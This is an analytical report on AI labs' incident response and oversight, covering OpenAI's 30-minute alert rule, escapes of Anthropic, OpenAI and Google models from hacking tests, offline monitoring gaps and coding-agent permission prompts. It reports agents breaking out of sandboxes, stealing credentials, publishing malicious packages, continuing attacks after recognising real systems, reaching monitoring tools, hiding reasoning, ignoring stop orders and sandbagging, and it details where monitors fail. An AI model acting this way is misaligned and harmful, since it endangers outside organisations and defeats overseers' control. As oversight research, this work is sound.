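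OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers the highest-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The 30 minutes for ruling out a real problem start when that page goes out.

OpenAI requires the monitoring for evaluations and for reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success) whenever the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a stronger model then in development, might have critical hacking abilities. It later extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use.

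Only the second half-hour counts as decision latency, because nobody has the signal until the alert arrives. OpenAI set no limit on how long a monitor may take to detect a problem, or on how long a pause may take to carry out.

CyberScoop (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reported that unresolved issues would "automatically pause the work". But OpenAI describes a process in which people pause the work, so the run continues if everyone misses the page.

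### What existed in August and what came later

When OpenAI published its technical report on the intrusion on 26 August, the notifications, the page and the expected pause were already in use, and the company was extending them to more workloads. Responders could also end an experiment outright. OpenAI was still working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page within a short time. It also planned to introduce the company-wide shutdown tool, the severity-graded list of behaviours that trigger escalation, and the clearer rules on stopping and restarting runs. In the accompanying post, OpenAI named "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal.

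OpenAI quickly introduced automatic stopping for its customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes monitors that halt potentially unauthorised activity without waiting for staff. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. Elsewhere, such as in software that calls the model directly, the task ends. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it applied this monitoring to all external use of the model with tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). An automatic pause is probably easier to justify here than in research, because a user is often present to confirm whether the action was wanted, and interrupting one task does little harm.

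An incident on 20 September tested the internal system. An agent training on an information-retrieval task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside its sandbox. Pistillo and colleagues used this incident to illustrate their three lags. According to Beijing Business Today's (2026) summary of OpenAI's disclosure, reviewers had the alert within about 18 minutes, well inside OpenAI's target. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown that should have ended the run failed, which at least partly explains the two and a half hours that followed the alert.

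If this was a highest-priority alert, a pause was due about 48 minutes after the escape, and the run continued for roughly two hours after that. The failed shutdown suggests a problem in carrying out the stop, though reviewers may also have been slow to decide. A broken automatic stop can lengthen the delay if staff assume it worked and don't check. The mechanism may not have been the one OpenAI promised in August, since that one was meant for evaluations whose responders stayed silent, and here people had the alert within minutes.

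OpenAI rated this escape as less serious than earlier incidents, blocked the route at two independent layers and decided not to restart the run. Its next published progress came on 23 October, when *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for containing models during training and testing. OpenAI had attacked these environments with its own strongest models, which found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised severity triggers or rules on who may stop and restart a run, or to have announced that the promised company-wide shutdown tool is finished.

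### One hour against a day

OpenAI estimates more than a day's warning before the Hugging Face breach, which is ample time to apply the new rule. If notification and decision took one hour of a 24-hour warning, 23 hours would remain to carry out the stop, about four times as long as responders needed to begin halting runs on 19 July.

If the estimate is right, a far slower rule would also have protected Hugging Face, so the page and the default would have mattered more than the half-hour limit. The limit could have helped on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. A pause would have been due at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents finished reading the company's stored secrets. But somebody would have had to answer a page at five on a Sunday morning and find the right runs to stop.

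The cases in the following table are invented. Times are in minutes from when the monitor surfaces the activity, and a pause takes 15 minutes to carry out.

| Invented case | Staff alerted | Decision to stop | Run stopped | Lasting harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the full hour and harm takes a day | 30 | 60 | 75 | 1,440 | Almost 23 hours to spare |
| Nobody reads the page for six hours | 30 | 420 | 435 | 180 | 4 h 15 min too late |
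| Nobody reads the page and the system ends the run after 15 minutes of silence | 30 | 45 | 60 | 180 | 2 hours to spare |
| The agent copies private data within 12 minutes | 30 | 60 | 75 | 12 | 63 min too late |

If each of the three teams misses one page in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss the same page once in a thousand. But teams can fail together, for instance on a public holiday or when the paging service is down. Agents might also cause the failure, since in July they obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Raftari therefore recommends that logging systems and kill mechanisms use identities and infrastructure that the agent under test cannot reach. Termination after an unanswered page removes most of the risk, as long as the timer runs where the agent can't interfere with it.

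When harm occurs within minutes, faster decisions may not prevent it. In the last invented case, the private data is gone 18 minutes before staff hear of the problem. The two half-hours are upper limits, and if every step took a tenth of its allowed time, the run would stop after seven and a half minutes, in time to prevent the harm. An alert as fast as the one on 20 September would still have come too late. Raftari concludes that a control must hold a consequential action before it crosses the boundary, an approach called blocking monitoring. An organisation could find out where this is necessary by comparing the shortest observed time to harm with its alert and stop times under a realistic workload, including many simultaneous runs.

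False alerts also take up staff time. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 runs a week, ten of which are dangerous. The monitor catches nine of the ten and raises a false severe alert on 1 per cent of the harmless runs. The company then gets about 109 severe alerts a week, or about one every hour and a half, and 92 per cent of them are false. If one person from each of the three teams spends the full half-hour on every alert, the work takes about 160 hours a week, or about four full-time jobs.

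If these responders clear four in five of the false alerts in time, they pause 29 runs a week, 20 of them harmless. That is still the right policy if failing to stop a dangerous run does more than about 2.2 times as much damage as pausing a harmless one, and most intrusions into other companies would easily do that much. The greater danger is that a responder who has seen a hundred false alerts starts to expect the next one to be false too, much like the tiring reviewer in Turan's simulation. If the responders wrongly clear two of the nine dangerous runs, the rule does not stop those two. How well the rule works therefore depends heavily on the number of severe alerts, which OpenAI does not seem to have published.

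### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's rule gives whoever wants a run to continue half an hour to show that the alert is false, and the run is paused if doubt remains. Under ordinary escalation, by contrast, anyone who wants to stop a run has to persuade others that the danger is real, and the run continues while they argue. The rule probably also makes it easier for an engineer to halt an expensive run at three in the morning, since the engineer is following procedure and does not have to win an argument first.

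OpenAI wrote that teams must "conclusively determine" that the flag is a false positive, which is a high standard of proof. If responders take this to mean 99 per cent certainty, they will pause whenever the chance of real danger is above 1 per cent. That makes sense if failing to pause when the danger is real is at least 99 times as bad as pausing unnecessarily. This may well be true for an evaluation that staff can resume the next day, but it is less obvious for a training run that occupies much of a company's computing power.

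OpenAI's August system, however, was not a full pause by default, because it stopped a run only if somebody acted. Until automatic termination works reliably, a run can continue when nobody answers the page, so the burden of proof has not fully shifted to those who want to keep it running.

The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a "false positive". The 27 June alert was accurate, because agents were sweeping OpenAI's network for open ports, but on-call staff saw no reason to stop the run. If a false positive is an alert about something that didn't happen, the rule would have forced a pause that day. If the term also covers alerts about real but harmless activity, the same staff could have wrongly dismissed the alert well within 30 minutes. The rule would then set a deadline for judging an alert but give little protection against a wrong judgment.

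The rule's effect also depends on how the monitor grades alerts, since only the most severe ones require a pause, and on how much responders pause. OpenAI expects them to pause "the relevant activity", but in July, agents from many separate runs were sharing logins and tools. Pausing only the run that triggered the alert would have left the others working with whatever it had already passed on. The rule also doesn't cover behaviour that no monitor flags. More behaviour may go unflagged in future, because OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

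The half-hour rule also doesn't cover restarts, although OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July did more damage than any slow response that month. Raftari would allow a restart only after the organisation has fixed the cause of the failure, not just the last exploit it observed, and has confirmed that the new boundary holds under a supervised attack. OpenAI's October tests, in which its own models tried to break out, come close to meeting the second condition. The company has promised to decide who approves a restart, but a named approver could still accept weak evidence.

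### Stop thresholds fixed before a run

A stricter design would take the decision away from the people on call. Raftari's, for example, has one threshold for pausing a run and another for ending it. The thresholds rely on a detector that continually estimates the probability that an agent will cross a boundary within a set period. It uses six indicators: repeated failure at the task, probing of boundaries, unexpected outside contact, communication between runs, changes in privileges and loss of monitoring data.

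Suppose the thresholds were 5 and 30 per cent. An agent that keeps failing its task might score 2 per cent and continue. If it then contacts an unexpected server, the estimate rises to 12 per cent and the system pauses the run for independent review. If it also gains administrator rights, the estimate reaches 45 per cent, and the system blocks the action and ends all related runs. None of these steps requires anyone to answer a page. The responders of 27 June had evidence of at least two of the six indicators, boundary probing and communication between runs. A system of this kind could have paused the run while they investigated.

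The estimates are hard to produce. Serious escapes are rare and differ from each other, so there is little data to show that one combination of indicators means 12 per cent and another 45. A badly calibrated detector would stop many harmless cybersecurity tests, in which agents are supposed to probe and break into systems. Raftari acknowledges this and would count unmanageable false alarms as grounds for revising or rejecting that part of the framework.

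Raftari predicts that teams with fixed thresholds and centralised incident command will contain incidents faster than teams that escalate at their own discretion, but this has not been tested. The proposed experiments would compare the two approaches in otherwise matched exercises, using simulated company networks with planted weaknesses and no route to real systems. They would record response times, false stops and reviewer workload. Because the hypothesis combines two changes, a faster response would not show whether the fixed thresholds or the single commander had helped. Adding a third group with a commander but no fixed thresholds would separate the two effects.

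Evidence from real incidents is mixed so far. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during evaluations of OpenAI's models. OpenAI later reported that the institute stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. This was faster than OpenAI's own responses of 19 July and 20 September. It shows that containment in about an hour is achievable, but the comparison is weak evidence about fixed thresholds because the institute may have had a much smaller system to shut down.

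OpenAI already uses slower thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines levels of dangerous capability in advance. A model that reaches the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Doubt led to caution here too, when OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in early August because it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Weeks later, further tests confirmed that it had. But these thresholds are based on what a model can do, not what it is doing at a given moment, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees them.

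### Rules at other companies

No other leading AI company appears to have published a deadline for deciding on an alert. Anthropic has come closest to describing a comparable system. Its August account of changes made after its own test intrusions, which Raftari summarises, describes classifiers that block suspicious tool calls in real time, terminate the task and alert people. Because the task stops before anyone reviews it, a slow reviewer can prolong a mistaken stop without prolonging the danger. A rule like OpenAI's would matter at Anthropic mainly for activity that the classifiers flag without blocking, or for deciding whether to halt related runs.

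Anthropic also paused some of its training. The company told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It had earlier argued that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Google and Meta, whose models also reached outside systems during tests, do not seem to have published a comparable rule on response times or default pauses.

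### What stopping has cost

Immediately after the July intrusion, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each workload before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

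OpenAI paused its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, 39 days after tracing the intrusion to its own agents. At the start of September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The company moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. Anthropic made a similar move with about 150 product engineers, according to Beijing Business Today.

Few of these costs have public figures. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored models use to generate their output, whether or not it ever raises an alarm. OpenAI said only that the wider security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". These costs can't all be attributed to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was also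 preparing for Astra's hacking abilities and told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models a second time on 25 September, while ChatGPT and other public services kept running. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made after the July attack had proved insufficient. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on US government websites, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) noted that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape of 20 September. The run itself had ended within hours, but on that account OpenAI took five days to reach the larger and more expensive decision to call a general pause.

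This pause had no fixed end. OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restart. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI also expects to pause again as AI develops. Four weeks later, OpenAI's October post on containment included plans for resuming frontier training.

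On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The article does not date the researchers' first warning, so the time between that warning and the decision to hold the model back is unknown. A long delay would have been less dangerous to the public here than during a live run, because customers could not use the model until OpenAI released it.

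## Anthropic and Google test intrusions that came to light late

Models from Anthropic and Google entered the systems of real organisations during hacking tests in the first half of 2026, and the companies found out in late July or afterwards. Nobody at either company appears to have had any warning, whereas OpenAI's staff had warnings for weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Among the AI cases, the Anthropic and Google intrusions are the strongest evidence that oversight can fail for lack of information, because there was no pending decision to speed up.

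Both companies used tests from Irregular, a firm that evaluates the security risks of AI models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

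### Three incidents found in two days

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by three models. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company of the same name online and attacked that instead. Across these runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

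Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model then used to enter the company's database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's web application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic later reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5 per cent of the time.

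OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that none of the targets had detected the attacks, though Anthropic had managed to contact only two of them by then.

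Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April, so they went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. It gives no dates for the others. Anthropic stopped the evaluations less than a day after the review began and sent the notifications three days after it had identified the incidents. With faster approval, it could have stopped the evaluations some hours earlier and sent the notifications a weekend earlier, but the attacks were over by then.

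With better information, Anthropic might have prevented some of the harm without responding any faster. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions and published its package at around the 1,400th. If the actions were evenly spaced, Anthropic had between 7 and 25 hours to notice that a supposedly sealed test was online and end it. A same-day response like that of 23 July could well have been quick enough.

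A session limit ended the run while the model was preparing another malicious package. The only recorded outside intervention came from PyPI, which did not know about the test. Its automatic security systems removed the first package in under an hour.

### The January incident that the first review missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had many transcripts to review, so it relied on AI agents to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR. They recorded a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for six to eight months. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September.

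If someone had investigated the January run within a few weeks, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed the internet connection before the April incidents. They had at least two months, which was enough time even for a committee that met once a month to act. Irregular says the break-ins by different companies' models came from the same issue, so a single fix would probably have prevented most of them.

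The model's behaviour in the January run could have served as a warning, because it attacked outside systems after being unable to abort its task. Raftari argues that an agent with an impossible task needs an authorised way to finish, such as reporting that it is blocked, asking for help or stopping. If such an exit had existed and been connected to an alert, somebody would have learned in January that the test was broken.

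In its July review, Anthropic missed one incident and misjudged the ones it found. It first described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards carrying on and that their behaviour had been reckless. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July, and that wanting to disclose promptly had limited its analysis. Prompt disclosure was probably still worth it, since the affected organisations needed to know about the incidents and the explanation could wait.

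After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, then had Claude closely read the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Raftari commented on the July review that an audit is only as credible as its coverage. By that standard the second search is much better evidence, although it depends heavily on a Claude model recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

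### Gemini and the seven weeks of silence

Google's case resembles Anthropic's, but far fewer facts are public. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. The fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one system, and entered the other two with credentials it had found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped in each case when it recognised that the company was real, which was after it had gained access.

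Irregular says it notified all the relevant AI companies in late July. According to Anthropic, Irregular did not know about the faulty set-up until Anthropic's review, so Irregular seems to have passed the warning on within about four days. Google then contacted the affected companies but made no public announcement, and confirmed the incidents on 18 September only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think public disclosure was required, and Raftari adds that Google reportedly judged that the companies had suffered no damage.

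The intrusions were already over during the seven weeks between notification and confirmation, and there was no agent left to stop, so that delay does not count as decision latency here. We don't know how quickly Google acted on the warning, because the date it contacted the companies is not public. The companies' names, the version of Gemini, the length of the intrusions and the data the model accessed are also not public. Google has published no technical report, and the record consists of company statements and journalism.

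| Case | When it happened | When the company learned of it | Time unnoticed | Action after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude incidents | The earliest in April | 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Evaluations stopped the same day, notifications by 27 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August or soon after | 6 to 8 months | Disclosed on 9 September |
| Gemini | May | Late July | 2 to 3 months | Google contacted the companies on an unknown date |

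Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public misread these events. Irregular now describes the incidents at OpenAI (separate from the Hugging Face intrusion), Anthropic, Meta and Google as one issue, which would make them mainly a problem of managing a supplier and only secondarily one of four companies losing control of their models. This reading seems right about why the machines were online, but it explains less about why the models kept going, which Anthropic now attributes partly to how they reasoned.

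The supplier explanation also helps show why nobody noticed. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left each side with its own expectations of how the tests would run. Each could assume the other had checked the network. Neither side knew they disagreed, so they had no meeting planned to resolve it.

When a company doesn't disclose an incident, other companies can take longer to discover their own. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published an account of its failure, and Irregular could warn the other companies because Anthropic had told it what the search found. If OpenAI had decided not to disclose its incident, the Claude and Gemini break-ins might have stayed hidden for much longer.

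### Offline monitoring as a chain

Anthropic and OpenAI both use offline monitoring for agents that do internal work, such as writing code or running experiments. An AI monitor reads an agent's transcript and flags anything suspicious. Further automated filters discard flags that look harmless. People read what is left, and escalate a case if they think it needs a response. A harmful action has to get through every stage to reach someone who can act on it:

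chance of escalation = share monitored × share flagged × share kept by filters × share escalated by reviewers

Suppose a company monitors 90 per cent of its agents' activity, the monitor flags 80 per cent of the harmful actions it sees, filters keep 70 per cent of those, and reviewers escalate 90 per cent of what they read. No single step misses more than 30 per cent, but together they catch only about 45 per cent of harmful actions.

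Outsiders cannot do this multiplication for a real company, because the published figures cover only parts of the chain. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, invented transcripts showing harm a misaligned model might do. Anthropic has published how often its monitor flags these attacks, but not how often they get through the later filters and reach a person. Those filters could easily be the weakest stage, since they reduce around 100,000 flagged transcripts a week to about 50 that people read. OpenAI has reported that its monitor caught everything employees had flagged independently, but this is reassuring only if employees notice more than the obvious cases.

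To judge the chain from monitoring to escalation, outsiders would need to know the share of activity monitored in each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. The synthetic attacks would also have to resemble real ones. Companies would need to publish the lag between an event and its detection, which determines whether offline monitoring can limit the damage or only explain it afterwards. In a 20-hour run, a one-hour lag leaves plenty of time to intervene.

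A company can calculate a lag only for events it has found, though, so published lags need careful reading. Anthropic's figures in July would have omitted the January break-in, which would have raised the average sharply once discovered. A company that never searches its old transcripts could therefore report shorter lags than one that does.

The main weakness in the Claude cases was how little activity Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to a post on ai.rud.is (2026) about Anthropic's August risk report, all the cybersecurity incidents it covers took place where Anthropic sampled 0.2 per cent of activity. If runs are sampled at random at that rate, the chance of picking at least one of the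 six July runs is about 1.2 per cent. A 50 per cent chance would have required sampling about 11 per cent, and a monitor would still have had to detect the intrusion in the transcript.

More flags do not help if people cannot deal with them, and here Anthropic does provide some evidence of delay. Its staff review the environments in which models train, because a faulty task can teach a model to cheat. By spring 2026, automated checks were finding faults faster than people could assess and fix them, which was a problem of latency. Reviewers also made errors of judgment, dismissing some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for repair.

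### Gaps in the August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discloses other failures that nobody detected in time. One involved an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored offline. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started several others, also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. As ai.rud.is points out, people found out from the deletion itself. Better escalation would not have protected those jobs, because there was no earlier signal to escalate.

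A longer gap affected the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that a classifier meant to catch dangerous biological requests did not run there from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people had some 133 million conversations. A setting intended for internal testing had switched off the blocking and, by accident, the logging. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and staff checked 62 that it had flagged as high-risk and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

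For most of a year, then, the lack of alerts could be mistaken for a lack of misuse. An inexpensive safeguard would be to send a known test case through every monitoring system each day and raise an alarm if any system fails to flag it, which might have exposed the fault within a day.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The company also corrected its previous risk report, which had not considered the contractor platforms, and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. The original judgment was wrong because information was missing, so quicker deliberation in February would have produced the same answer.

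A company that discloses gaps in its monitoring can look worse than one that doesn't. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found some of the revelations alarming, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to report them all. The public record is not enough to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring has more gaps than its competitors'.

According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March testing the monitoring pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins independently. The agreement gave METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the incident period. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

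If monitoring might miss the serious cases, a company's quick responses to the alerts it does receive are weak evidence that its agents are safe.

### Stopping the action before anyone reviews it

The classifier that Anthropic introduced in August monitors evaluations for aggressive probing of the test environment, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It combines blocking monitoring with a pre-authorised response, because it stops the action and ends the task while alerting a person. In the Claude incidents, it would have alerted staff to what they were missing and acted immediately. Under OpenAI's half-hour rule, people still have to order the pause.

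Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models while it put the new measures in place, and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused training in the riskier environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some of those environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier. A check of recent internal evaluations found other misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

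Anthropic then asked which of its safeguards would have caught the three July incidents. It reports that the new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. It also tested safeguards built for other purposes, including the cybersecurity classifiers that protect its released models, a classifier that checks actions in its coding tool Claude Code, and part of its offline monitoring.

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
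|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Claude Code classifier | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% of actions, a probable miss | Flagged the run, but only because the model described the harm |

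The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run, whose behaviour worries Anthropic most, because the monitor classified the activity as a permitted exercise. Human reviewers would then have had nothing to escalate, so more staff and faster response times would not have changed the result.

The cybersecurity classifiers did best, but Anthropic cannot use them in these tests. They trigger within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe a hacking exercise, so they would stop almost every run before it measured anything. The new classifier's task is harder because it must let a model attack its assigned target but stop it from attacking anyone else. Its results come from incidents Anthropic already knew about, and they don't show how often it will halt legitimate tests or miss an unfamiliar kind of escape.

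Some other remedies are simpler. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and tell the model which systems it may access. A connection test before the January run would have taken minutes and made any later intervention unnecessary.

### Poor work that raises no alarm

A break-in leaves evidence that someone can recognise later, such as a stolen password or a connection to a stranger's server, but deliberately poor work may leave none. In a hypothetical case, a model completes 30 per cent of its ordinary research tasks but only 20 per cent of equally difficult safety tasks, and nothing in its reports shows that it is holding back.

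A monitor that reads one transcript at a time would probably miss this. Models often fail at hard tasks, so a single abandoned solution looks like an ordinary failure. The pattern appears only when someone compares many results. If the tasks were independent, an experimenter would need roughly 290 of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual significance level. A faster route from monitor to manager would not help, because the monitor would have nothing to report. An open refusal would alert staff on the first task.

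## Permission prompts for coding agents

A coding agent that asks its user before each risky action has nearly the shortest possible approval chain. The software displays the question at once, and one person interprets it, decides, and carries out the decision with a keystroke. The agent waits for the answer, so an unanswered prompt blocks the action. A slow answer wastes working time but does no damage, and if an approved action does harm, the cause is a wrong judgment or missing information. Delay still matters indirectly, because people who tire of waiting can switch the prompts off or approve them unread.

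### Prompts, allowlists and waiting

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code shows the user a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or a file change before acting, and the user allows or denies it. Users can approve some actions in advance, such as running a code formatter, by adding them to an allowlist. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Codex can edit files and run commands inside a sandbox but must ask before doing anything outside it, which often means a mundane network request. Both products also have a mode with no prompts, and both now offer automatic approval, in which a second model reviews the request in the user's place.

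The software has to enforce the wait, because an instruction to the agent may not be enough. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and kept going after an order to stop.

The agent does nothing while a permission prompt is open. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of a report Anthropic published in February 2026. One prompt during such a turn adds little delay if the user answers in eight seconds, but the same turn takes about an hour if the user has gone to lunch. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have needed a person's approval. At eight seconds each, approving them would take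 96 minutes, spread over the whole job. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says that command-by-command review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

### How users respond

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent.

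Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed, and 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed them or told the program to stop prompting them about shell commands. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own allow rule for such commands. Most of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program, so allowing it approves almost everything in advance. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI.

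Experience also changes how people supervise. Anthropic's February report, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, found that new users interrupt the agent in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in around 9 per cent. The use of full automatic approval also rises with experience, from about 20 per cent of sessions to over 40 per cent, though Anthropic cautions that some of this rise may come from users changing a default setting to suit their preferences. Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and watch the work instead. Time to harm then matters again, because they interrupt after the agent has started to act.

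*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 reports of file damage by agents and traces 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 reports the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do. The 80 reports are about 28 per cent of the total, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts. The comparison is rough because the groups of users differ, but it means the count alone can't show that prompts prevent damage. The 31 uninformative prompts are more useful evidence. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

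### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If exactly three prompts in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1 per cent of requests in real use but refused 90.3 per cent of the overeager actions that OpenAI invented to test it. Anthropic takes its users' high approval rate as a sign that many approve prompts without thinking, and points out that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to run tests does, and they may reject a plan as a matter of taste.

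Better evidence of carelessness comes from a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*. In it, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70 per cent against 43), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the results give little reason to hope that warnings alone will make users careful.

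In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners, surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny depends on time pressure as well as on trust and the stakes. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since fatigue may explain them just as well.

People also disagree about which requests should be refused. When reviewers labelled the 125 agent actions in Turan's simulation study, they agreed only moderately on which were risky, with a kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. To measure carelessness, an experimenter therefore has to slip in plainly wrong requests and count how many are approved.

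### How auto mode decides

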